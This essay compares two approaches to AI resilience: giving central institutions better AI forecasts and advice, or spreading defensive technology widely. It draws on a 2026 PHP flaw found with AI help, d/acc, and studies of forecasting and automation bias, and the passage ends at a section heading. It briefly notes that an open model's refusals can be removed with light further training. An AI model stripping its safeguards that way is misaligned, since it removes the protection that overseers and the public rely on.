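# Strengthening central institutions or decentralizing defense: two models of resilience to AI

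## What resilience means and two questions about who provides it

Resilience to AI is a society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm that AI causes or makes worse. Criminals might use a model to break into a hospital's computers, for example, or a head of government might misread a crisis that AI has sped up. People who want more resilience disagree about whom to strengthen. Some would improve the forecasts and advice that reach central institutions, such as governments, military commands and international agencies, whose decisions bind or protect many people. Others would spread protective technology so widely that people are safer no matter who governs them. Two software flaws that became public in October 2026 illustrate the disagreement.

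### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language for websites. When a visitor opens a page, a server running PHP assembles it and sends it to the browser. Volunteers maintain PHP, and it runs roughly 75% of the websites whose language the tracking firm W3Techs can identify, according to AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026).

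On October 21 the PHP project released fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell. Under certain conditions, they let an attacker without a password run code on someone else's server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains how one of them works. If a request reached PHP's memory limit at a particular point, PHP could leave half-finished internal data behind and later treat it as valid, which corrupted memory.

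*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers came across worrying bugs in PHP in 2024 but saw no way to exploit them, and nobody fixed them. On August 1, the security company Calif found the flaws with the help of a large language model and built working exploits. Alphabet's security company, Wiz, also found them, using its own AI research tool and models from Google and OpenAI. Wiz wrote that before AI, the manual work would have been difficult and even harder to scale.

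Who should have the tools to deal with such a flaw? Governments came late to this one, although a national agency seems the natural candidate. The White House learned of the problem on October 16, eleven weeks after Calif found it and five days before the public fix. Cybersecurity agencies around the world then told site owners to update or go offline, and the Dutch agency took its own site down as a precaution. Kelly (2026) reported in *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was urging federal agencies to patch a week after the release.

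A few large firms did better. Calif reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, and the people involved arranged for the biggest web hosts to get the fixes before anyone else. Whittaker, who had expected mass break-ins, concludes that the arrangement worked because the flaws stayed mostly secret and the mass break-ins did not happen. However, Amazon's security team saw someone try to exploit the flaws on one of its decoy servers on October 17, and could not tell how the attacker had learned of them.

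Everyone else who runs the software faced a risk once the fix became public on October 21, because attackers could study it to work out where the hole had been, and AI makes that quick. About 1.5 million of the 2.6 million hosts in data from the firm Censys were running versions of PHP for which no fix existed, AsiaOne reported. The danger was greatest for small sites whose owners have little technical help. OpenAI's *Collective cyberdefense* lists duties for "every organization", including using cheaper models for broad coverage and the most capable ones for the hardest problems. That is sensible advice for a bank, but the owner of a village choir's website probably wouldn't follow it.

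The problems continued into November. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reported that a suspected China-linked group used an AI-assisted exploit to take full control of 25 servers and reached a network with ties to the US government. On November 19, Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported fixes for seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because the October fix was incomplete.

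The people who write software fixes may also provide resilience, though the usual list of agencies, firms and users leaves them out. The PHP Foundation has one full-time staff member, and AI has both helped and burdened it, according to The Kathmandu Post's *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026). Bug reports keep rising while the number of contributors stays about the same. OpenAI had started a program for maintainers like these in June. Its *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes pairing the company's most cyber-capable models with human experts who review what the models find, so that volunteers do not simply receive more reports.

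### Resilience and the safety of the model

AI developers could have reduced the danger from PHP2Shell by changing their models to refuse to write exploits, or somebody could have reduced it by repairing PHP. Resilience is about the second kind of work, which changes the world in which people use AI rather than the AI itself. It includes preventing harm, absorbing it and recovering from it. A patch prevents harm if it arrives before the attacker. The Internet Archive absorbed some harm when it went offline briefly until it had dealt with the problem. Whoever cleaned up the 25 servers was working on recovery.

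*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) drew a similar line by sorting research on machine learning (ML) safety into four problems. Robustness means building models that hold up against attackers and in unusual situations. Monitoring means detecting misuse and discovering functions that a model hides. Alignment means building models that represent human values and pursue them safely. Systemic safety means using ML to address broader risks to how people handle ML systems, such as cyberattacks. Only systemic safety falls under resilience as defined above. Hendrycks and colleagues also call a robust model "resilient", which can mislead because they mean a property of the model.

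The two kinds of work can interfere with each other. A model that refused every request touching on exploits would have refused Wiz as well. Refusals are also weaker protection for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, observes in *d/acc* (2025) that a user who wants forbidden behavior from an open model faces only the "speed-bump" of training it a little further. Model safety is still useful, but a society cannot count on every model behaving well, whoever is using it, and so has reason to fix its servers too.

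### The offense–defense balance and the order of inventions

The offense–defense balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend, and it differs between technologies. PHP2Shell is a useful example because attackers and defenders had the same kind of AI, which one might expect to leave the balance unchanged.

A hypothetical example shows why it need not. Suppose that finding a flaw takes either side 100 hours of skilled work. The attacker needs another 100 hours to build an exploit, while the defenders need 10 hours to write a fix and 200 to install it on the servers that matter. Attack then takes 200 hours and defense 310, about one and a half times as long. Now suppose AI cuts the time needed to find flaws and build exploits to a tenth and changes nothing else. Attack falls to 20 hours and defense to 220, eleven times as long. Both sides save time, but the defenders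 save less because most of their work is installation, which AI did not speed up.

The same calculation could also favor defenders. If hosting companies update their customers' sites automatically, most of the 200 hours disappear. If defenders find a flaw first and keep it quiet, as Calif and its partners largely did for eleven weeks, they can do the slow work before attackers start. So the balance between attackers and defenders depends on how protection reaches people as well as on what AI can do, and people can deliberately change it.

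Differential technology development means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to technologies that increase it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002, and *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) worked it out for research funders and policymakers. The paper's model case is climate change, where governments sped up low-emission energy technologies so that they would displace fossil fuels sooner.

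Sandbrink and colleagues divide the technologies that reduce risk into safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A safety technology, such as a carbon capture device on a coal plant, modifies the dangerous thing. A defensive technology, such as a sea wall, lowers the risk without changing the dangerous thing. A substitute, such as a solar farm, offers similar benefits with less risk. In the PHP case, training a model to refuse is a safety technology and a patched server is a defensive one.

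The strategy requires that somebody can foresee what a technology will do and that somebody can change when it arrives. The authors claim only that each requirement is sometimes met. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the journal version, keeps both requirements under the new name. Foresight is difficult with AI that finds bugs, because it is hard to say whether the technology is defensive or increases risk. Calif used it defensively in August, but by October a group that broke into servers had AI help as well.

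The strategy also doesn't specify who should hold the protection. Sandbrink and colleagues address governments, philanthropists and companies, and a funder could follow their advice by paying for either a national defense system or a cheap device in every home.

### Three senses of "decentralized"

Arguments about who should hold the protection tend to depend on what people mean by "decentralized", which can describe at least three things: who makes the decisions, who operates the protection, and who owns the technology or can inspect it. A system can easily be decentralized in one of these senses but not in another. Anyone can read PHP's source code, so inspection is about as decentralized as it can be for software. Operation is mostly decentralized too, because thousands of companies and individuals run their own servers. But a small group decided who would get the fix early and on what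 day the public would get it.

Other combinations are common. WordPress.com runs on PHP, which is open source, but the company Automattic operates the site and could tell its customers that they were safe. Their protection depended on both a central operator and open code. By contrast, someone who buys an air filter with a secret design can switch it on without asking anybody, but cannot check what is inside.

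Buterin calls centralized control "a spectrum", and treats secrecy in biotechnology, including vaccines, as a mild and overlooked form of it. In a scene he sets in 2042, a new virus appears and researchers publish open instructions for a vaccine that any modern medical facility can make. Publishing the instructions opens up ownership and production, but a patient would still need a facility to make the vaccine.

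From here on, decentralized defense means protection that many people or organizations can obtain and operate without a central body's permission. The PHP fix did not meet this definition until October 21.

### Two questions that the debate merges

The argument about centers and crowds involves two separate questions. The first is who is equipped, a center or many people. The second is what they are equipped with, either better judgment, which helps them decide, or better protection, which makes an attack or an accident less harmful whatever they decide. Together, the answers give four possible combinations.

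| | Better judgment | Better protection |
|---|---|---|
| **A center** | Forecasts for leaders | A national cyber shield |
| **Many** | Public prediction markets | Air filters, freely available patches |

Forecasts for leaders are a form of decision support, which means tools that give decision-makers predictions, base rates, options or considerations they have overlooked. For example, a defense minister might ask how often troop movements like those on the country's border have led to war.

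A prediction market offers something similar to anyone who looks. People trade contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents roughly implies a 60% chance. In Buterin's scene, such markets put the chance of at least 10,000 cases in the city at 60%, and a resident with an immune condition becomes more careful.

A national cyber shield would let one agency block attacks or repair machines on everyone's behalf. The agencies in the PHP case did little of this for the public. They judged the threat on behalf of many people and issued warnings, but left the repairs to others.

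Defenses in this cell, such as air filters and free patches, are attractive because they protect people who may never have heard of the threat. In Buterin's imagined outbreak, most residents do nothing at first and rely on the filters already in the buildings around them. But somebody must still install the filter or patch, as the owners of outdated servers found.

The grid sorts tools by who ends up holding them, which can differ from who made them. For example, a large company that gives volunteers its best bug-finding model is equipping the many, though it can stop providing the model.

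The two proposals take opposite approaches to resilience. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt published a research agenda whose section on systemic safety proposed using machine learning to strengthen cyberdefense and to give political leaders and command centers better forecasts and advice.

Buterin set out defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in a 2023 essay and developed it further in 2025. He wants to speed up technologies that favor defense and spread power, so that people stay safe without having to assume that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

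Anyone who moves from the 2021 proposal to Buterin's changes two things, and evidence for one change may have no bearing on the other. If leaders turned out to ignore good forecasts, that would count against relying on judgment, and prediction markets might have the same weakness, but the case for a national cyber shield would be unaffected. If a would-be autocrat took over the agency that runs the shield, that would be a reason to distrust central institutions, but not to prefer filters to forecasts. The proposals also overlap, since the 2021 agenda includes protection against cyberattacks and Buterin is as enthusiastic about prediction markets as about clean air.

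## The 2021 case for giving leaders better tools

The argument for giving leaders better forecasts and advice takes up only four paragraphs of the 2021 agenda. Hendrycks and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. AI that works reliably is still dangerous if the people who direct it decide badly.
2. Institutions may direct the most powerful future systems.
3. The most pivotal decisions fall in crises, when events move quickly and people are uncertain.
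4. Machine learning can improve forecasts and bring up considerations that people have neglected.
5. Researchers should therefore build such tools for political leaders and command centers.

The conclusion also depends on two unstated assumptions: that leaders would use the tools, and that leaders who understood a situation better would act in ways that are safer for other people.

### The Cold War analogy

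Hendrycks and colleagues use nuclear weapons to argue that a reliable technology can still be dangerous. The weapons worked as designed, but misunderstanding and political turbulence during the Cold War led to several close calls. Similarly, an AI system in a command center might do exactly what its operators ask, but they might ask for the wrong thing because they have misread an opponent.

The analogy serves that purpose, since one example is enough to refute the idea that a technology is safe once it works properly. It is much weaker evidence that better information tools would have prevented the close calls. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because five missiles seemed too few for a real attack. A more accurate system would have helped that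 night, but the danger came from a machine built to inform decision-makers, and it mattered that Petrov was willing to disbelieve it.

Nuclear weapons also differ from AI in who controls them. During the Cold War, a handful of governments controlled them, so it was fairly clear whose judgment needed improving.

### Who directs AI, and when

Hendrycks and colleagues write only that institutions "may" direct the most powerful systems. Elsewhere in the paper, they expect companies to set the goals of some future systems and warn that some companies do not solely pursue the public interest. If companies direct the most powerful systems, a forecasting tool for a head of government could go to someone who does not control them. The White House learned of the PHP flaws late, and no forecast would have let it direct a model it did not control.

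A follow-up paper helps with this problem by widening the group of users. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), including Hendrycks and Steinhardt, built a first version of the forecasting test that the 2021 agenda had suggested. They hoped that automated forecasts would eventually assist legislatures, regulators, industry and user associations, and company managers.

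The claim about crises is harder to assess, because Hendrycks and colleagues assert it without evidence. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) give some reasons for it in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. In a crisis, leaders have little foresight, emotions are strong, and people must decide quickly, perhaps on gut reactions. Their example is the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis.

However, the 2021 paper's introduction cites a report for the US Defense Department which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety occur early in its development. This is compatible with the claim about crises, since engineers make the early decisions and leaders make the later ones, but it affects where effort should go. If a military decides at the design stage that an AI system may return fire without a human order, a president with an excellent forecast has little left to decide when the shooting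 starts. Hendrycks and Mazeika reconcile the two ideas to some extent by quoting the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas "lying around". On that view, work done years earlier shapes the decisions leaders make in a crisis.

Some terrible decisions also happen slowly. *New problem profile*, by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, uses the 2003 US invasion of Iraq as its example. The government had months to think about the invasion, so the example counts against the emphasis on crises. But it supports better forecasting, because the government relied on an intelligence claim that Iraq "highly probably" had weapons of mass destruction, which readers could interpret quite differently. A number would have been clearer. 80,000 Hours adds that the decision process lacked rigor at best and was heavily biased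 at worst. A forecasting tool seems much more likely to help with a lack of rigor than with bias, because officials who have already made up their minds can easily ignore a numerical forecast too.

### Forecasts and neglected considerations

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed two kinds of decision support. One is a system that assigns probabilities to events over the next few months or years, such as a war, an epidemic or an industrial shortage. People would judge it partly by its calibration, which means that about 70% of the events it rates as 70% likely should happen. The authors thought machine learning might eventually beat human forecasters because it could combine more sources, work faster and be nonpartisan. When Hendrycks and a co-author restated the agenda on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, they mentioned a use that concerns AI directly. A better estimate of a rival's progress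 could stop someone from rushing out an unsafe system in the false belief that the rival is further ahead.

The other tool is an advisory system that suggests questions worth asking. It supplies base rates and options, and might also identify the people a decision affects and note trade-offs. Where a forecast would give a minister the probability of an invasion, an advisory system might point out that the troops on the border would run out of fuel in nine days and suggest asking about fuel deliveries.

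Zou and colleagues consider this second kind of help more valuable for reducing risk. Forecasting tournaments refine estimates for questions people already ask, but the worst dangers may be ones that people implicitly treat as almost impossible. Their example is a possibility that most people treat as if it had a one-in-ten-million chance, while a few argue that the chance is closer to one in ten.

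The difference can be worked out. If the true probability of an event is *p* and someone's estimate is *q*, a standard measure of how much information the person would gain by moving to *p* is

*p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

Moving a probability estimate from 30% to a correct 33% gains about 0.003 bits. Moving one from one in ten million to a correct one in ten gains about 1.86 bits, roughly 600 times as much. These gains depend on the new estimates being correct, and most possibilities that people ignore probably deserve to be ignored. Leaders would soon stop listening to an advisory system that raised a hundred of them before every meeting. Such a system is also hard to score, because there is no list of the considerations that a cabinet should have thought of.

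### Predicting the past

Forecasts are easier to score, but the answers can take years to arrive. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest testing a system on pivotal historical events while giving it only data from before those events. For example, one could ask it how likely the collapse of the Soviet Union looked in 1980. Zou and colleagues point out that human forecasters can't practice this way because they already know what happened.

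Zou and colleagues collected 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments, along with more than 200 gigabytes of news articles sorted by date. They trained models on questions that closed or resolved before May 11, 2021, and tested them on later ones. The models could retrieve only articles from before each question closed. On yes-or-no questions, the best model was right 65% of the time, compared with 92% for the combined forecast of the human participants and 50% for guessing. Larger models and access to news both helped. So in 2022 the claim that machine learning could improve on human forecasts was still unproven, although models have since become far better at forecasting.

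Later information can easily invalidate the test. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes how it can leak in when a model searches the web for old news. An outlet may have updated an article after its publication date, and the order of search results can reflect later events. Fixed monthly snapshots of the news avoid both problems. But a model can also have learned the answer in training, so a fair test on the Cuban Missile Crisis would need a model trained on nothing written after October 1962.

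Testing on pivotal events has a further weakness even if nothing leaks. If researchers choose only the occasions when something dramatic happened, a system that always predicts drama will do well, so they would also need to include all the quiet weeks when a war looked possible but did not come. Near misses are also hard to score. A model that gave nuclear war a 20% chance in October 1962 might have been right or badly wrong, and we can't tell which from a single peaceful outcome.

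This matters most for the disasters that motivated the proposal. Suppose a system correctly gives a catastrophic war a 0.1% chance each year. The average wait for the first such war would be a thousand years, so nobody could check the figure by comparing forecasts with outcomes. Zou and colleagues quote the statistician and essayist Nassim Taleb and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who wrote in 2013 that no one had worked out how to run a forecasting tournament for probabilities below 1%.

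### Warnings about the tools

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warned that users might rely too much on a forecasting system, and that a careless presentation of its results might encourage them to take risks. Zou and colleagues explain that a leader who hears that an event has a 3% chance may assume it won't happen. That assumption would usually be right, but over twenty independent decisions with a 3% chance of disaster each, the chance of at least one disaster is about 46%. A forecast may also increase leaders' confidence more than their knowledge, and so lead them to act more boldly.

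Forecasts can also encourage people to do nothing. A leader might wait for a reliable forecast when it would be cheaper to reduce the danger immediately. In an epidemic, for instance, closing a market in the first week costs little, but by the time a precise estimate of the spread is available, closing it may no longer help.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also call this line of research "tentative", because work on forecasting might make AI more capable in general, which could create new dangers. Zou and colleagues suggest that safety researchers should stop working on forecasting if that side effect is hard to avoid.

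### How far the agenda trusts central institutions

The 2021 paper calls the decision-making half of its proposal "speculative". In an appendix, it rates cyberdefense three out of three for both how neglected it is and how much progress researchers could make, and rates decision-making two out of three on both.

The cyberdefense half does not specify who the defender is. Hendrycks and colleagues want machine learning to detect intruders, find vulnerabilities in code and eventually apply patches, and they ask researchers to concentrate on clearly defensive techniques. A national agency could run such tools, but so could a hospital or the people who maintain PHP. One of their reasons for the work does favor central control. They argue that some AI systems may be "unsuitable for proliferation" and will therefore need secure computers, which assumes that somebody should hold those systems and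 keep them from everyone else.

Hendrycks and colleagues also did not think that powerful organizations could be left to look after safety. In their introduction, they warn that competition may push both companies and regulators to neglect it. Boeing, for example, took shortcuts on its 737 MAX and pressured inspectors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. They add that strong safety rules almost always come after a catastrophe, and that lobbying or the fear of falling behind foreign competitors can block them. It is a little odd that the same paper then proposes better information as the remedy for leaders' bad decisions, since a forecast would not have removed the commercial pressure on Boeing's managers.

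### Why they proposed technical work

Hendrycks and his co-authors chose their remedy with their readers in mind. They expected most of them to be technical researchers in machine learning, so they asked what people with those skills could do about dangers in the setting where AI operates. They acknowledged that technical fixes have limits and called policy and governance work integral to safe deployment. Hendrycks commented on the paper in the *Alignment Newsletter* in 2021, writing that he wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety. To avoid putting them off, he and his co-authors had left out the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and mostly only hinted at human extinction. He described the section on systemic safety as technical research that reduces governance risks.

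The proposal also drew on older ideas. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, had been interested in how institutions decide for several years. Moss, Clayton and Green trace this interest to a 2017 profile that Jess Whittlestone wrote for 80,000 Hours, which ranked better institutional decision-making among the most pressing problems to work on. Hendrycks acknowledged the connection in his 2022 post, where he and his co-author describe systemic safety as using AI to further "longtermist or EA goals". (Longtermists give great weight to the far future, and EA is short for effective altruism.)

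The 2021 paper cites Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting*, a book on what makes some people unusually good at predicting world events, and borrows its method of scoring forecasters on correctness and calibration. It also cites Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda on the politics of AI. Dafoe wanted the people who build and use advanced AI to have the right goals and incentives, as well as the worldview, time, training and support to use it for everyone's benefit. The 2021 tools could improve a leader's worldview and might save some time, but they do not address the leader's goals.

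### Well-informed leaders with bad aims

The main objection to the proposal is that a leader with better information may use it for bad ends. An invader could use an accurate forecast to choose the week when a neighbor's allies are least likely to help.

People who worked on institutional decisions knew that better tools don't give leaders better values. Effective Thesis' *Improving Institutional Decision-making* reports that the Effective Institutions Project judges decisions by how altruistic their motives are as well as by technical competence. Rethink Priorities' *Disentangling improving institutional decision making* separates efforts to improve institutions' values from "value-neutral" work, such as building decision tools, and finds that the value-neutral work usually has a less clear path to doing good. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves, writing about AI systems, observe that an agent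 can be knowledgeable and rigorous without being honest, just or kind, which is equally true of presidents.

The 2021 paper's readership explains why it proposes tools, but doesn't fully explain why it leaves out leaders' aims. The 2022 post was for effective altruists, who would not have been put off by talk of catastrophe. In that post, Hendrycks and his co-author list three criticisms of the work on decision-making, but all three concern forecasting itself or its side effects on AI progress, not what leaders want. Similarly, in a table in the 2021 appendix of the hazards that each line of research reduces, Hendrycks and colleagues credit better decision-making with helping against unforeseen and rare events, but not against people who attack or deceive.

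Their best reply is that their argument concerns mistakes, and even selfish leaders want to avoid some mistakes. Neither superpower wanted to start a nuclear war over a misunderstanding. A tool that corrected the misunderstanding would have served both governments and their people without making either government kinder. The authors could add that they never offered the tools as a substitute for governance work, and that a president would find it harder to mislead a legislature with access to the same forecasts.

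This reply is convincing for accidental wars, but it applies less widely than it seems to, because leaders often gain from risks that other people bear. Suppose a leader is deciding whether to send troops to a disputed border. He values the resulting popularity at 10 and the harm to himself from a war at 100, so he sends them if he thinks the chance of war is below 10%. If he believes it is 5% and an accurate forecast shows 20%, he holds back and everyone is safer. But if he believes it is 20%, an accurate forecast of 5% leads him to send the troops, which creates a 5% chance of war for millions of people who gain nothing from his popularity.

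The tools' benefit therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from mistakes, which the 2021 paper does not estimate. Dafoe's agenda had listed both inadvertent war between great powers and "robust totalitarianism", in which AI helps leaders take control away from the public. Better forecasts could make such a war less likely, but they would also help a dictator predict where protests would happen next.

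## Whether better information makes institutions decide better

A forecasting tool helps leaders who want to avoid a mistake only if it is accurate, their institution uses it, and using it improves their decisions. The 2021 proposal depends on all three conditions. By late 2026 the evidence for accuracy is strong, at least for questions with clear answers that arrive within months. Governments' record of using good forecasts is much worse, and there is little evidence on whether leaders who take advice from AI decide better.

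### How well AI systems forecast

AI forecasters are usually compared with superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test. A few months later, according to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialized AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special tuning a little over 61. Someone who gave every event a 50% chance would score 50, and someone who was always certain and always right would score 100, so even the best human and AI forecasters are still far from perfect.

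Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024. The people and the machines answered different questions, and the institute admits that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable with time. ForecastBench also gives the AI systems the current market price for questions it takes from prediction markets. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by August no forecaster on the leaderboard had clearly beaten that price. A system could therefore do well on these questions largely by copying a human crowd.

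Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a fairer comparison in which people and bots answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the round from early 2026. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros"), picked by Metaculus for their track records, answered 99 questions and could discuss them for three days. The bots answered in the last hour and a half without seeing the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus compared the combined forecast of the ten bots that had done best on other questions with the Pros' combined forecast. If a yes-or-no question resolves yes, the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* is the probability the bots gave to yes and *p* is the probability the Pros gave. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

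*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the average scores since 2024. The right-hand column below converts each score into the probability the bots would have given to an event that happened, if the Pros had given it 60%.

| Round | Bots' score | Bots' probability where Pros gave 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
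| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The summer gap was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a government would have to choose its forecaster carefully. But the claim that machine learning could match good human forecasters, unproven in 2022, now looks right.

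Leaders often need conditional forecasts, however. A minister wants to know how likely war is if she sends troops and how likely it is if she doesn't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts such forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI.

Even correct conditional forecasts can mislead. Suppose that half of all weeks on a border are tense. In a tense week, the chance of war is 20% without extra troops and 10% with them. In a calm week, it is 1% either way. The government sends troops in nine out of ten tense weeks and one out of ten calm weeks. War then breaks out in about 9% of the weeks with troops and 3% of the weeks without. A forecaster who gives those two figures is right, but a minister who thinks the troops cause the difference will keep them at home in tense weeks, when sending them would halve the chance of war.

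### Why US intelligence agencies ignored their own forecasts

In 2010, the US intelligence community opened a prediction market on its classified network, where staff traded points on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a certain date. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

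Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the market's forecasts with 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded intelligence reports. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so experienced analysts read them and estimated the implied probabilities. On average, the market's probabilities were about 11 percentage points (0.114) closer to what happened. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019) objects that people who volunteer for a market may simply be better forecasters than their colleagues. That is a good reason not to credit the market mechanism itself, but an agency can use the forecasts whatever the reason for their accuracy.

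The agencies also paid for a public forecasting competition from 2010 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and another psychologist, Barbara Mellers, won it. By the project's own account, repeated in *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*, its best forecasts beat the classified market by about 34%, even though the market's traders could see secret information.

Hardly anyone used the forecasts from the market or the competition. One official estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market in its lifetime, and none of the 25 national security professionals whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include forecasts like the competition's in a report. The National Intelligence Council took charge of the market for a while, then returned it to the research agency that had helped start it. That agency did not consider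 running a permanent service part of its job, and the funding ran out in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues asked the interviewees what would have made such programs last. Bureaucratic obstacles, such as analysts having no professional reason to use the forecasts, were mentioned by 60%. Decision-makers' lack of interest was mentioned by 56%, and 48% said that people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% mentioned difficulty of use, and 8% mentioned opaque methods. One interviewee suspected that mid-level officials feared a record of their errors. Another thought that most important decisions did not depend on whether a probability was 20% or 40%. A former analyst had assumed that the forecasters were bored people without a real job. These are the opinions of people who already knew the programs, so the percentages don't measure causes very precisely, but interviewees least often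 mentioned the problems that better software would most obviously fix.

AI could remove some of the other obstacles. One interviewee complained that the forecasts came without the reasoning behind them, but a language model can write out that reasoning. Alexander says that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, whereas an official can ask an AI forecaster any question. That might help with the complaint that forecasts were accurate but not useful, though it would not help an analyst who fears having a record of being wrong.

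The interviewees proposed finding a powerful sponsor, perhaps an undersecretary who controls money and asks to see the forecast. Most also supported requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them, though a few feared that this would become a formality. FAS's *Collaborative Intelligence* recommends training senior leaders to interpret probabilities and reviewing how forecasts affected decisions, which are jobs for managers rather than machine learning researchers.

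### Governments that adopted forecasts or AI advice

Britain launched its own forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020 to improve its intelligence analysis. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies predict things like whether China will invade Taiwan by a given date, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* reports that the results are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the tournament has improved any decisions.

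The United Arab Emirates has given AI the most prominent role in government. Its prime minister announced that the National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of federal bodies and government companies from January 2026, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*. Membership solves the lack of sponsorship that caused the American market to fail, but ministers can still ignore the system's advice.

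We may learn more about what makes governments adopt a forecast from more routine uses. At the Czech National Bank, a machine learning model predicted quarterly economic output with an average error of 0.22 percentage points, against 0.21 for the bank's economists, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026). Hunt (2026) reports in *UK government to use AI to improve global preparation for climate shocks* that Britain's foreign ministry and its weather service will work together on AI weather forecasts to help other countries prepare for disasters. Central banks and weather services already make forecasts on a schedule, have staff whose job is to use them, and soon find out whether they were right. The American market lacked the first two of these advantages, and a cabinet facing a possible war usually lacks all three.

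### What advice does to the people who receive it

Getting an official to read good analysis also does not guarantee better judgment. In Stastny and Lehner's study, the experienced analysts gave their own probabilities before and after reading the intelligence reports, and on average their estimates were no more accurate afterward.

Conversation with an AI system seems to do more. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions. Some could consult a language model instructed to forecast well, others could consult one instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates, and a control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. People with either of the stronger models were roughly a quarter more accurate than the control group. That gain is encouraging, but it is a little worrying that the overconfident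 model helped nearly as much as the good one. Users may have benefited from the information and discussion without being able to tell which probabilities to trust.

Trusting a wrong answer can make even specialists much less accurate. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%. Many of them would presumably have read the same scans correctly without the suggestions.

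Whether an adviser like this does more good than harm depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose an official is right 70% of the time when working alone and, like the inexperienced radiologists, 80% of the time with good advice and 20% with bad advice. The adviser then has to be right five times in six for the official to do as well as they would alone. A leader who asks about unusual crises, where nobody has measured the adviser's accuracy, can't know whether it is right often enough to help.

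Knowing about AI helps people somewhat in deciding when to rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly too reluctant to take its advice, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those who knew most. Many government officials are probably in the middle group. Britain's defense ministry does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify the AI's output, according to Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*.

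People may also lose the benefits of forecasting when a machine does it for them. Harford argues that good scenario planning is useful partly because experts and decision-makers have to think through an uncertain future together. Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarized. A minister who is simply given a forecast gets neither benefit, although one who had to answer an AI adviser's questions might get some of each.

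### Language models in simulated crises

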